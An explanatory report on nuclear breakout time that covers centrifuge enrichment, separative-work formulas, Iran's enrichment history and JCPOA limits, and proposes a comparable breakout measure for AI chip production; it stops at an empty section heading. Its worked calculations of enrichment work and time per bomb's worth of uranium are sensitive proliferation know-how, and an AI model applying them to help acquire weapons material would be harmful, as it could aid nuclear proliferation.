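# Breakout time in uranium enrichment and a comparable measure for AI chip production

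## How uranium is enriched and how AI chips are made

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. Diplomats and arms-control analysts use it to judge how long other governments would have to react if a state turned its enrichment plants to making bomb material. In the 2015 negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States wanted an agreement that kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more.

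A similar calculation could be made for AI. Developers train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips, and a single company in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading ones, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. The United States and several allies already restrict exports of the chips and of the machines that make them. If governments agreed to limit the largest AI systems, they would want to know how quickly a party that broke the agreement could build such a system. There is no settled way to calculate this yet, and developing one requires some knowledge of both uranium enrichment and chip production.

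### Uranium and the centrifuge

Uranium from a mine is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in mass. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, and 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in most reactors and all uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) puts the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium at 20%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235.

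The two isotopes are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical reactions can't separate them. Enrichment plants instead use the 1.27% difference in their masses. A plant feeds uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures, into gas centrifuges. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the industry's trade body, each centrifuge holds a rotor 3 to 5 metres tall and 20 centimetres wide that spins at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and a slow vertical circulation of the gas carries the lighter isotope to one end of the cylinder and the heavier one to the other. Separate pipes at the two ends draw off a slightly enriched product and a slightly depleted remainder, called the tails.

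A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, meaning the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is only 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in the product as in the tails. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges into a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment level and in parallel to raise the quantity. Even with first-generation centrifuges, 30 to 40 stages in series are enough to reach the levels that weapons need.

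For calculations, a centrifuge can be treated as doing a roughly fixed amount of separation a year. The unit is the separative work unit (SWU), which is calculated from the masses and concentrations of the uranium going in and coming out. It has the dimension of mass, not energy. The energy needed per SWU depends on the method. Older gaseous-diffusion plants, which pushed the gas through porous barriers, used about 2,500 kilowatt-hours, while a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50.

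Centrifuges vary widely in how many SWU they deliver a year. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from the 2015 negotiations, lists Iran's machines. It was written by Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran's first-generation IR-1 had been performing at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and the more advanced IR-2m was rated at 5. European machines deliver 40 to 100, and the 13-metre American Centrifuge about 350. News reports usually give only the number of centrifuges, which is a poor guide to enrichment capacity without the type.

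### One plant for fuel or for a bomb

According to the World Nuclear Association, fuelling a typical large reactor (1,000 megawatts) for a year takes about 140,000 separative work units (SWU). Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet estimates that producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. It assumes a bomb needs some 27 kg of uranium, containing about 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore do the separative work for about 28 bombs a year. The Physics Today article also puts the number in the "dozens".

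A bomb takes far less enrichment work than a reactor's fuel, and counting atoms helps explain why. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant has to remove about 860 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 140 atoms. To go from there to 90%, it has to remove only about 132 more. This count is crude, because real plants lose some uranium-235 to the tails and because separative work is not simply the number of atoms removed. The proper calculation gives a less extreme result, with about 70% of the work of reaching weapons grade done by the time the uranium reaches 5%, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's graphic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019). Ordinary reactor fuel that is still in gas form has therefore already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

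A centrifuge plant built to make low-enriched uranium can produce weapons uranium without being rebuilt. The World Nuclear Association page states that weapons uranium would have to come from plants "specially designed" for it, which is wrong for centrifuges, or at least badly misleading. A centrifuge contains only a few grams of gas at a time, and operators can flush it in less than an hour. They can then feed the plant's own low-enriched product back into the same cascades and start producing highly enriched uranium within days, a procedure that Wood, Glaser and Kemp call batch recycling in their Physics Today article. Operators can also re-pipe some of the machines into longer, narrower cascades, which can take several weeks or months but makes much better use of the machines. In the article's example, a plant with 36 cascades of an early Pakistani design, 5,904 machines in all, runs on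 natural uranium. It yields about 40 kg of highly enriched uranium in a year with batch recycling, and more than 90 kg with 12 of the cascades re-piped.

### Latent capability

A state with a civil enrichment plant therefore has much of what it needs for a nuclear weapon, whether or not it wants one. This is usually called nuclear latency, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop in Washington, describes latency as having many or all of the technologies, materials, facilities and expertise for nuclear weapons without full operational weaponization.

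Latency alone does not show what a state intends, as the workshop's participants accepted. They widely regarded Japan as having a significant latent capability because of its nuclear fuel cycle, and one argued that Japan had never decided to develop weapons. Many thought Iran was pursuing latency, but not all agreed that latency was all it wanted. One participant distinguished latency from hedging, in which a state also works on things that only a weapon requires. Some governments may value latency for its own sake. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, argues that a state may be able to deter others merely by making them believe it could build a bomb at any moment.

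Sweeney's 2014 dissertation, *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, measures a state's latency as the time it would need to acquire a weapon, and develops a simulation to estimate that time. The simulation assumes that the state has already decided to go ahead. Breakout time is also counted from that decision, but it covers only the production of the uranium. It does not measure how likely the state is to make the decision, so Japan and Iran could both have a breakout time of six months even though governments would treat the two cases differently.

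Workshop participants also discussed whether corporations could have latent capability, but did not reach a consensus. This is a side issue for nuclear weapons but hard to avoid in AI, because companies own most of the relevant machinery. Epoch AI estimates that five American technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### From wafer to accelerator

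An accelerator is a finished AI chip package. Nvidia's H100, the company's most advanced model in 2024, is a convenient example to follow through production. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, also uses it as an example.

Nvidia designs the chip but has no factory to make it in. Designing a cutting-edge model takes a year or longer. Nvidia sends the design files to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The files are used to make photomasks, which work somewhat like stencils for each layer of the circuit. The raw material is a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 300 mm across. In photolithography, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask. Developing the coating leaves a pattern, and chemicals then etch away the material the pattern doesn't cover. The factory repeats this for each layer, first for the transistors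 and then for the metal wiring above them, in a process of several hundred steps. The most demanding layers require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Each step processes a whole wafer, so the industry measures a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month. A finished wafer carries many copies of the same chip, called dies, which machines cut apart and test. Contamination or a slight error at any step can ruin a die. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

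A working processor die must still be combined with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make an H100. With ordinary memory, which supplies data too slowly, the processor would run far below its rated speed. HBM consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and linked by vertical connections through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Its version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the H100's processor die and six HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them.

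All of this takes months even when nothing goes wrong. In its estimates of what chipmakers consumed in 2025, Epoch AI puts processor die production roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before.

By the same estimates, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. The rest of the wafers went into other products. More wafers would have produced hardly any more accelerators that year, because packaging and memory were already nearly fully used. An enrichment plant's capacity can be given as a single number in SWU, but a country's output of accelerators is limited by whichever is scarcest of at least three capacities (processor wafers, packaging and memory), which often belong to different companies.

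### From accelerators to a training run

Accelerators are installed in servers, which are mounted in racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100, and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. An AI data centre consists of buildings full of these racks, with their power supply and liquid cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats electricity as the main factor in where companies can build them. A finished chip can't be used for training until it is installed in such a data centre.

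Training is the process in which an AI model learns from very large amounts of data, with thousands of accelerators working in parallel. It is the most compute-intensive part of developing a model (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

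The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s. The data centre that OpenAI has planned at Abilene, Texas, has an estimated capacity of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, at which the same computation would take a little under three days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed. The target also changes, because the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

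Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's value in this unit by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

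The H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed and ignores its memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules, and these count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users, because of its fast memory. The unit is a fairer guide to performance in training, which is the use a breakout figure would cover.

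### Turning capacity into time

In 2015 Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, each able to do 1 SWU a year. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb took about 5,000 SWU, so the centrifuges would have needed a little over half a year, which matches the six to seven months in Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium cut this to three months.

Sastry and colleagues liken an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. A state's enrichment capacity can be converted into a breakout time in weeks or months, and if the comparison holds, its existing chips should convert into time in much the same way. Chip factories are harder to fit into the comparison because they make more of the machines and none of the final product, so it is unclear whether a state's chip-making capacity can also be converted into time.

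## Calculating breakout time from separative work

The 5,000 SWU used above for one bomb is a round figure. The exact amount depends on how enriched the starting uranium is, how far the state enriches it and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the waste.

### The mass balance

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium and puts out two. Let F be the mass of the feed in kilograms, P the mass of the product and W the mass of the tails (W for waste). Let f, p and w be the fractions of uranium-235 in those three streams, so that natural uranium has f = 0.00711. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium of either kind, which gives two equations, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235 alone:

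F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, solves them for the feed:

F = P·(p − w) / (f − w)

The operator chooses p and w, while f depends on the uranium available. Making 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3%, requires 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg of feed. The other 217 kg becomes tails, which contain about 42% of the uranium-235 in the feed.

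### The value function

The masses alone don't show how much work the separation takes. For that, physicists assign each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The separative work S is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

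V is a pure number, so S comes out in kilograms, and one kilogram of it is one SWU.

V measures how far the two isotopes are from being evenly mixed. It is zero for a fifty-fifty mixture and rises towards either end. The name "value" is misleading, because V does not measure price or usefulness. V is 4.87 for natural uranium and 5.77 for tails at 0.3%, but only 1.76 for weapons-grade uranium.

The formula follows, up to a choice of scale, from the requirement that a given centrifuge do the same amount of separative work in a year whatever the concentration of the gas it is fed. Suppose a machine splits 1 kg at concentration x into two halves, one at x + d and the other at x − d. The first-order changes in the value of the two halves cancel, leaving a net gain proportional to d² times the second derivative of V. A centrifuge multiplies the ratio of the two isotopes by a roughly fixed factor,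 so for a small step d is proportional to x(1 − x). The gain is therefore the same at every concentration only if the second derivative of V is proportional to 1 / (x(1 − x))², as it is for the function above.

The idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who worked on isotope separation for the British bomb project and set it out in a paper, apparently from 1941, that he never published. *Another Dirac* (Bernstein, 2010) reconstructs the fuller derivation that Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs gave in 1942. They explained the factor x(1 − x) by considering pairs of molecules. A separating device acts on all molecules alike, but its effort is useful only when the two molecules in a pair contain different isotopes, and x(1 − x) is proportional to the share of such pairs. In natural uranium, both molecules in almost every pair contain the heavy isotope, so almost all the effort is wasted.

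Dirac's version of V included a linear term, chosen so that natural uranium had a value of zero. Later authors dropped this term. Both versions give the same separative work because the mass balance makes any linear term cancel.

The SWU is a useful unit because enrichment costs rise with it. According to the MIT handout, S is proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and capital needed. In the handout's example, making 1 kg of 3% reactor fuel from natural uranium with 0.2% tails takes 5.5 kg of feed and a little over 4 SWU.

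### One significant quantity from natural uranium

The target mass in the formula is, by convention, the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20% or more. For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and for plutonium it is 8 kg of plutonium. The glossary distinguishes these amounts from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Significant quantities include the material that a state would unavoidably lose in conversion and manufacturing. Inspectors use them for planning, and a particular weapon might need less.

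At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 means 27.8 kg of uranium. With natural feed and 0.3% tails, each kilogram of product takes

S = 1 × 1.76 + 217 × 5.77 − 218 × 4.87

or, with the unrounded values, 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, which is about 193 SWU. The product itself contributes almost nothing to this sum. Nearly all the work goes into stripping some uranium-235 out of a very large mass of tails. Multiplying by 27.8 kg gives about 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity, made from 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

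Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gives 5,000 SWU, about 7% less. The choice of tails could account for the difference, since the formula gives 5,000 SWU for tails of about 0.35%. Simon Henderson's later explainer for the institute puts typical tails at 0.3 to 0.4%.

Richer tails reduce the separative work needed per kilogram of product but require more feed. Bernstein compares this to squeezing oranges, where it makes sense to leave some juice in each one and use more of them if oranges are cheap. A commercial plant chooses the tails level that minimizes cost. SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* (2020) finds that this level is about 0.3% when natural uranium costs $100 per kilogram and separative work costs $200 per SWU. A state in a hurry would care more about time than cost, so it would accept richer tails if it had plenty of feed.

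### Dividing by the centrifuges

At 1 SWU per machine per year, the roughly 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges that Iran was running in 2015 would have needed a little over seven months to do 5,400 SWU. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks Iran's nuclear programme, calculated a lower average of 0.79 SWU from production records at the Natanz plant. At that rate, the same work would have taken nine months.

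The table shows how the answer moves with both assumptions, for one significant quantity made from natural uranium by 9,000 machines.

| Tails | Natural uranium needed | Separative work | Time at 1 SWU per machine | Time at 0.79 SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.9 tonnes | 6,320 SWU | 8.4 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.3% | 6.1 tonnes | 5,360 SWU | 7.1 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.4% | 8.0 tonnes | 4,730 SWU | 6.3 months | 8.0 months |
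| 0.5% | 11.8 tonnes | 4,280 SWU | 5.7 months | 7.2 months |

None of these rows is outlandish, and the slowest case takes almost twice as long as the fastest.

The Wisconsin Project's estimate for the 9,000 machines is 6.8 months, which agrees with the six to seven months in Heinonen's fact sheet only because two differences in their assumptions cancel. Heinonen divides 5,000 SWU by 9,000 SWU a year. The Wisconsin Project divides 4,000 SWU by about 7,100 SWU a year, because it assumes a smaller bomb and machines with lower output. It counts 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium for the finished core plus an allowance for processing losses, for a total of 20 kg rather than Heinonen's 27.8 kg. Heinonen's quantity with the Wisconsin Project's machines would give 8.4 months, and the reverse combination would give 5.3.

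Output per machine is hard to estimate because outsiders infer it by dividing a plant's production by the number of centrifuges running. The Wisconsin Project points out that more machines may have been running when inspectors were away, or that Iran may have chosen to run them slowly. The uncertainty is greater for newer models. Iran has said that its IR-6 does about 10 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, estimate from production at the Fordow plant that it must have done at least 6.6. Rob Goldston, a Princeton physicist, uses data in an IAEA report to calculate 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175 IR-6 machines, or 5.2 per machine. A breakout time based on Iran's claimed output would be about half as long as one based on Goldston's estimate.

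Ratings are sometimes given in kilograms of uranium and sometimes in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which is only about two thirds uranium by weight. Combining a rating in one unit with a requirement in the other makes the result wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Stockpiles are also reported in either unit. For example, the 8,306 kg of low-enriched gas that Iran held in November 2015 contained about 5,600 kg of uranium.

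### Starting from partly enriched uranium

The calculations so far have used natural uranium as feed. A state that has been running a civil enrichment programme will usually have uranium that is already partly enriched, and using it as feed changes the breakout time far more than tails or machine output do. The next table varies only the feed, keeping the tails at 0.3%, the capacity at 9,000 SWU a year and the final product at one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium.

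| Starting enrichment | Share of the work already done | Uranium needed as feed | Separative work left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 0% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 7.1 months |
| 3.5% | 63% | 780 kg | 1,980 SWU | 2.6 months |
| 5% | 71% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 2.1 months |
| 20% | 90% | 126 kg | 513 SWU | 21 days |
| 60% | 98% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 5 days |

Henderson's explainer calculates separative work with a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, assuming tails of 0.4%. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% then takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from uranium enriched to 3.67% and 18 from uranium enriched to 19.75%.

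The separative work falls so fast mostly because the plant handles much less material. To make 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium, it has to process 218 kg of natural uranium but only 1.5 kg of 60% uranium. Each kilogram of the 60% feed takes more work, about 3 SWU against 0.9 for natural uranium, but the plant needs 145 times less of it. Each pass through a machine also shifts the concentration x further, because the shift is proportional to x(1 − x), which is about 34 times as large at 60% as at the natural level.

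With 0.3% tails, enriching a tonne of natural uranium to 5% takes about 630 SWU. Continuing to 20% brings the total to about 800, and continuing to 90% brings it to about 880. SciPython plots this curve and concludes that going from research-reactor fuel to weapons uranium takes little extra effort.

A stock of low-enriched uranium too small for one bomb still shortens breakout time. Heinonen estimated that if Iran ran 6,500 centrifuges and kept 500 kg of 3.5% uranium hexafluoride, breakout would take seven to eight months, compared with about nine months with no stock. The formula gives a similar result, a little over seven months. The 500 kg of gas contains about 340 kg of uranium, enough for 43% of a significant quantity, and the rest has to come from natural uranium, for a total of about 3,900 SWU.

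A state with a large stock of low-enriched uranium can also shorten its breakout time by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. With 3.5% feed, the Wisconsin Project assumes tails of 1%, which is richer than natural uranium. It calculates that 20 kg of product then requires 955 SWU and takes 1.6 months, compared with Heinonen's three months. The difference comes partly from the smaller bomb and probably partly from the tails, although Heinonen does not state a tails level. The Wisconsin Project estimates that in 2015 Iran had enough low-enriched gas for about seven bombs under these assumptions.

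### Iran's 60% stockpile

Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 9,040 kg of enriched uranium in gas form on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking its nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%.

Goldston, in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculates the separative work that had gone into this stock. The 60% uranium made up one twentieth of the mass but had taken about 55,330 SWU, half of the total. The rest of Iran's enriched uranium had taken 54,540 SWU. Enriching all of the 60% uranium to 90% would take another 564 SWU, about 1% of the work already done on it.

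Both figures follow from the formula. With 0.3% tails, enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 125 SWU per kilogram, so the total for 440.9 kg is within 0.1% of Goldston's. This would have required about 64 tonnes of natural uranium as feed. The formula gives exactly 564 SWU for the last step with 20% tails, a very rich waste stream by commercial standards, which is part of the reason the number is so low. With 0.3% tails, the last step would take about 1,330 SWU but would also yield more weapons-grade uranium. That is still only 2.4% of the work already done, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice of tails. The operator could also enrich the leftover 20% uranium again later.

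With 20% tails, the stock would yield 252 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or nine significant quantities, at about 62 SWU each. Goldston's cascade of 175 IR-6 machines, at 912 SWU a year, could therefore produce one significant quantity every 25 days. Iran had far more than one cascade. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that the machines operating in production mode at Natanz and Fordow in May 2025 could do about 130 SWU a day. They assume 96 SWU per weapon, partly because the IAEA describes the stock only as enriched "up to" 60%, so they use 54% to be safe. At that rate, each weapon would take less than a day.

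Nobody outside Iran can now redo this calculation with current figures. Since the attacks, the IAEA has been unable to say what the stockpile's size, composition or location is, or how many centrifuges Iran has. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had still not been able to verify the uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

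### What the division ignores

Dividing the required separative work by a plant's capacity leaves out the time the plant needs to change over, because it assumes a steady rate of separative work from the first day. The Wisconsin Project notes that operators have to run a newly started cascade for a while without drawing off any product, a process called passivation. Any re-piping adds to the delay.

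The formula also assumes that all of a plant's capacity turns into useful work, as it would in an ideal cascade, where streams of different enrichment never mix. Cascades laid out for reactor fuel fall well short of this when an operator uses them to make weapons-grade uranium. In the Physics Today example, re-piping a third of the cascades more than doubled the plant's yearly yield of highly enriched uranium, but dividing the SWU required by the plant's capacity would give the same breakout time for both layouts.

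Centrifuges also break down, and some may stand idle. Henderson calls perfect performance unlikely even without the sabotage that has repeatedly hit Iran's programme. Lincy and Milhollin call their result a theoretical minimum and think the real time would probably be longer, since Iran might use only some of its centrifuges or have technical problems.

The significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 already includes an allowance for material losses, so adding another would count them twice. A calculation that starts from the mass of a finished core, as the Wisconsin Project's does, needs a separate allowance.

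The calculation ends once there is enough weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride, a gas that cannot be used directly in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that converting pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components takes one to three weeks. This assumes that the conversion facilities exist, the state has tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the facility and assemble the device.

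For known machines and a known stock, nearly all of these omissions make the real time longer than the calculated one. A few weeks of set-up and conversion add modestly to a calculated time of seven months, but these steps matter much more for a state that starts from 60% uranium with thousands of advanced centrifuges. Changing over the cascades and making the metal could then take many times longer than the enrichment, and the number of SWU is of very little use for estimating how long either would take.

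## How the one-year breakout standard was used for Iran and what it missed

In April 2015 Iran and six other countries (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on the outline of a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. They completed the deal in July as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). In its summary of the outline, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and promised that the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

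### Working backwards from a year

Analysts usually calculate breakout time from a state's centrifuges and uranium. The negotiators instead set the time at one year and looked for limits that would produce it. They could adjust the number and type of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level.

Before the JCPOA, Iran had installed about 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the agreement. The deal left Iran with 6,104 IR-1s and let only 5,060 of them enrich uranium for the first ten years. The other machines went into storage under IAEA monitoring. For fifteen years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, down from about 10,000 kg, could not enrich beyond 3.67%, and had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant deep underground.

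Cutting only the centrifuges or only the enriched uranium stockpile would have left Iran's breakout time well short of a year. The table uses the separative-work formula to calculate the time for each combination, assuming one significant quantity, tails of 0.3%, and an output of 0.79 SWU per IR-1 per year. It leaves out the IR-2m centrifuges.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Stock of 3.67% uranium | Separative work needed | Time |
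|---|---|---|---|
| 18,472 | More than one bomb needs | 1,920 SWU | 1.6 months |
| 18,472 | 300 kg | 4,420 SWU | 3.6 months |
| 5,060 | More than one bomb needs | 1,920 SWU | 5.8 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg | 4,420 SWU | 13.3 months |

The limit on enrichment level mattered just as much. A stock of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium. If Iran had been allowed to hold that stock at 20% enrichment, it would have had more than the 126 kg needed for one bomb, and the 5,060 centrifuges could have produced the weapons-grade uranium for that bomb in under seven weeks.

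The US estimate of roughly a year assumed that the IR-1s would continue to perform several times below their theoretical capacity and that Iran would keep its cascades in the layout for reactor fuel. It applied only to the deal's first ten years, because from year 11 Iran could start replacing the IR-1s with advanced machines. Some contributors to the guide expected breakout time to return to two to three months by year 15, and others thought it could fall to a few weeks. *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, a defence of the deal by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, gave a more optimistic forecast, at least for years 11 to 13, forecasting that the limits on advanced machines would hold Iran's total capacity constant in that period.

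### Why a year

The IAEA had been setting similar time limits since the 1970s. Its standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits it to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material but defines neither term. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the numbers the IAEA uses for these terms to an advisory group of safeguards experts. The group proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

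The IAEA aims for inspectors to notice missing material in about the time a state would need to turn it into bomb components, called the conversion time. It estimates this time at 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which the state would have to enrich first. The goal is to detect a diversion within one month for material that could go straight into a bomb, three months for such material still inside spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium.

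The IAEA was already using a one-year standard for low-enriched uranium long before the JCPOA, but for a different purpose. The agency aims to detect a diversion within a year, and a state that used the full year could have finished the bomb components by the time inspectors found out. The negotiators' year had to cover both detecting a violation and responding to it.

Cochran thought the IAEA's goals were inadequate for this reason. For bomb-usable material, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, and neither is long enough for diplomatic pressure. He doubted that even a month was enough for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to refer the case to the UN Security Council. The conversion times themselves seemed reasonable to him. In 1945 Los Alamos finished the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

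Iran's case suggests that a year might also be too short for a response that had to go through the UN. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. It voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the first vote, so the delay is not a clean test of how long a UN response takes. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely even now, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto a resolution.

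American officials argued that a one-year breakout time would let them try sanctions and negotiation before deciding whether to attack. If Iran were two months from a bomb's worth of uranium, they said, only bombing could work in time. President Obama said in April 2015, in a statement reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Iran Nuclear Plan*, that bombing would set the programme back by only a few years and start another war.

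A critique published during the talks by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, rejected this argument. It said that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the plants. If Iran had already decided to race for a bomb, it was unlikely to change its mind halfway through, and the threat of immediate attack might deter it better than the prospect of a year's bargaining. FPRI also quoted Gary Samore, who had coordinated policy on weapons of mass destruction in Obama's White House, as saying that officials needed the one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and US allies.

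FPRI's point about deterrence is speculative, and so is the hope that sanctions would work within months. None of these arguments seems to justify twelve months rather than nine or fifteen.

### The estimate from 2013 to 2025

The longest series of public estimates comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* brings it up to early 2020. The table adds estimates from other groups.

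| Date | Situation | Estimated time for one bomb's worth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | Full centrifuge programme, some 20% uranium | About 1 month | Albright and Burkhard |
| Mid-2014 | Interim deal | About 2 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| April 2015 | Outline of the JCPOA agreed | 2 to 3 months | White House |
| January 2016 | JCPOA in force | 12.4 months | Albright and Burkhard |
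| February 2020 | Iran exceeding the limits | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| February 2020 | Iran exceeding the limits | 2.3 months | Wisconsin Project |
| May 2025 | Large stock of 60% uranium | Less than a day | Lincy and Milhollin |

The interim deal of November 2013 lengthened Iran's breakout time mainly by removing the most useful feed. Iran had 196 kg of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20%, which it diluted or converted to oxide under the deal.

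The decline in breakout time after 2016 began when the United States withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018. About a year later, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits one by one. By February 2020 it held about 1,500 kg of low-enriched gas, five times what the deal allowed, and had enriched some of it to 4.5%.

Albright and Burkhard explain why a stock of that size matters. Iran inherited a four-step process from Pakistan. One set of cascades enriches natural uranium to 3.5%, and others take it to 20%, then 60%, then weapons grade. A state with about 900 kg of uranium at 4.5%, or 1,250 kg at 3.5%, has enough for one bomb and can skip the first step, which is by far the most laborious. News reports often call this enough low-enriched uranium for a nuclear weapon, although the material still has to go through the other three steps.

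FPRI had warned that any limit on the stock had a weakness. A centrifuge plant keeps producing low-enriched uranium, so Iran had to keep giving it up for its breakout time to stay the same. If Iran wanted to break out, it could pretend that a conversion plant had failed or a shipment was late, and its stock would grow while other governments argued over whether anything was wrong. FPRI preferred a low limit on centrifuges, because Iran could get around that only by visibly installing more. Iran ended up openly announcing what it was doing, but it did exceed the stock limit before the limit on centrifuges. In early 2020 it still had only the permitted number of IR-1s in its main plant at Natanz.

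Once Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, even the IR-1s mattered much less, and by May 2025 the estimate was under a day.

### One bomb or an arsenal

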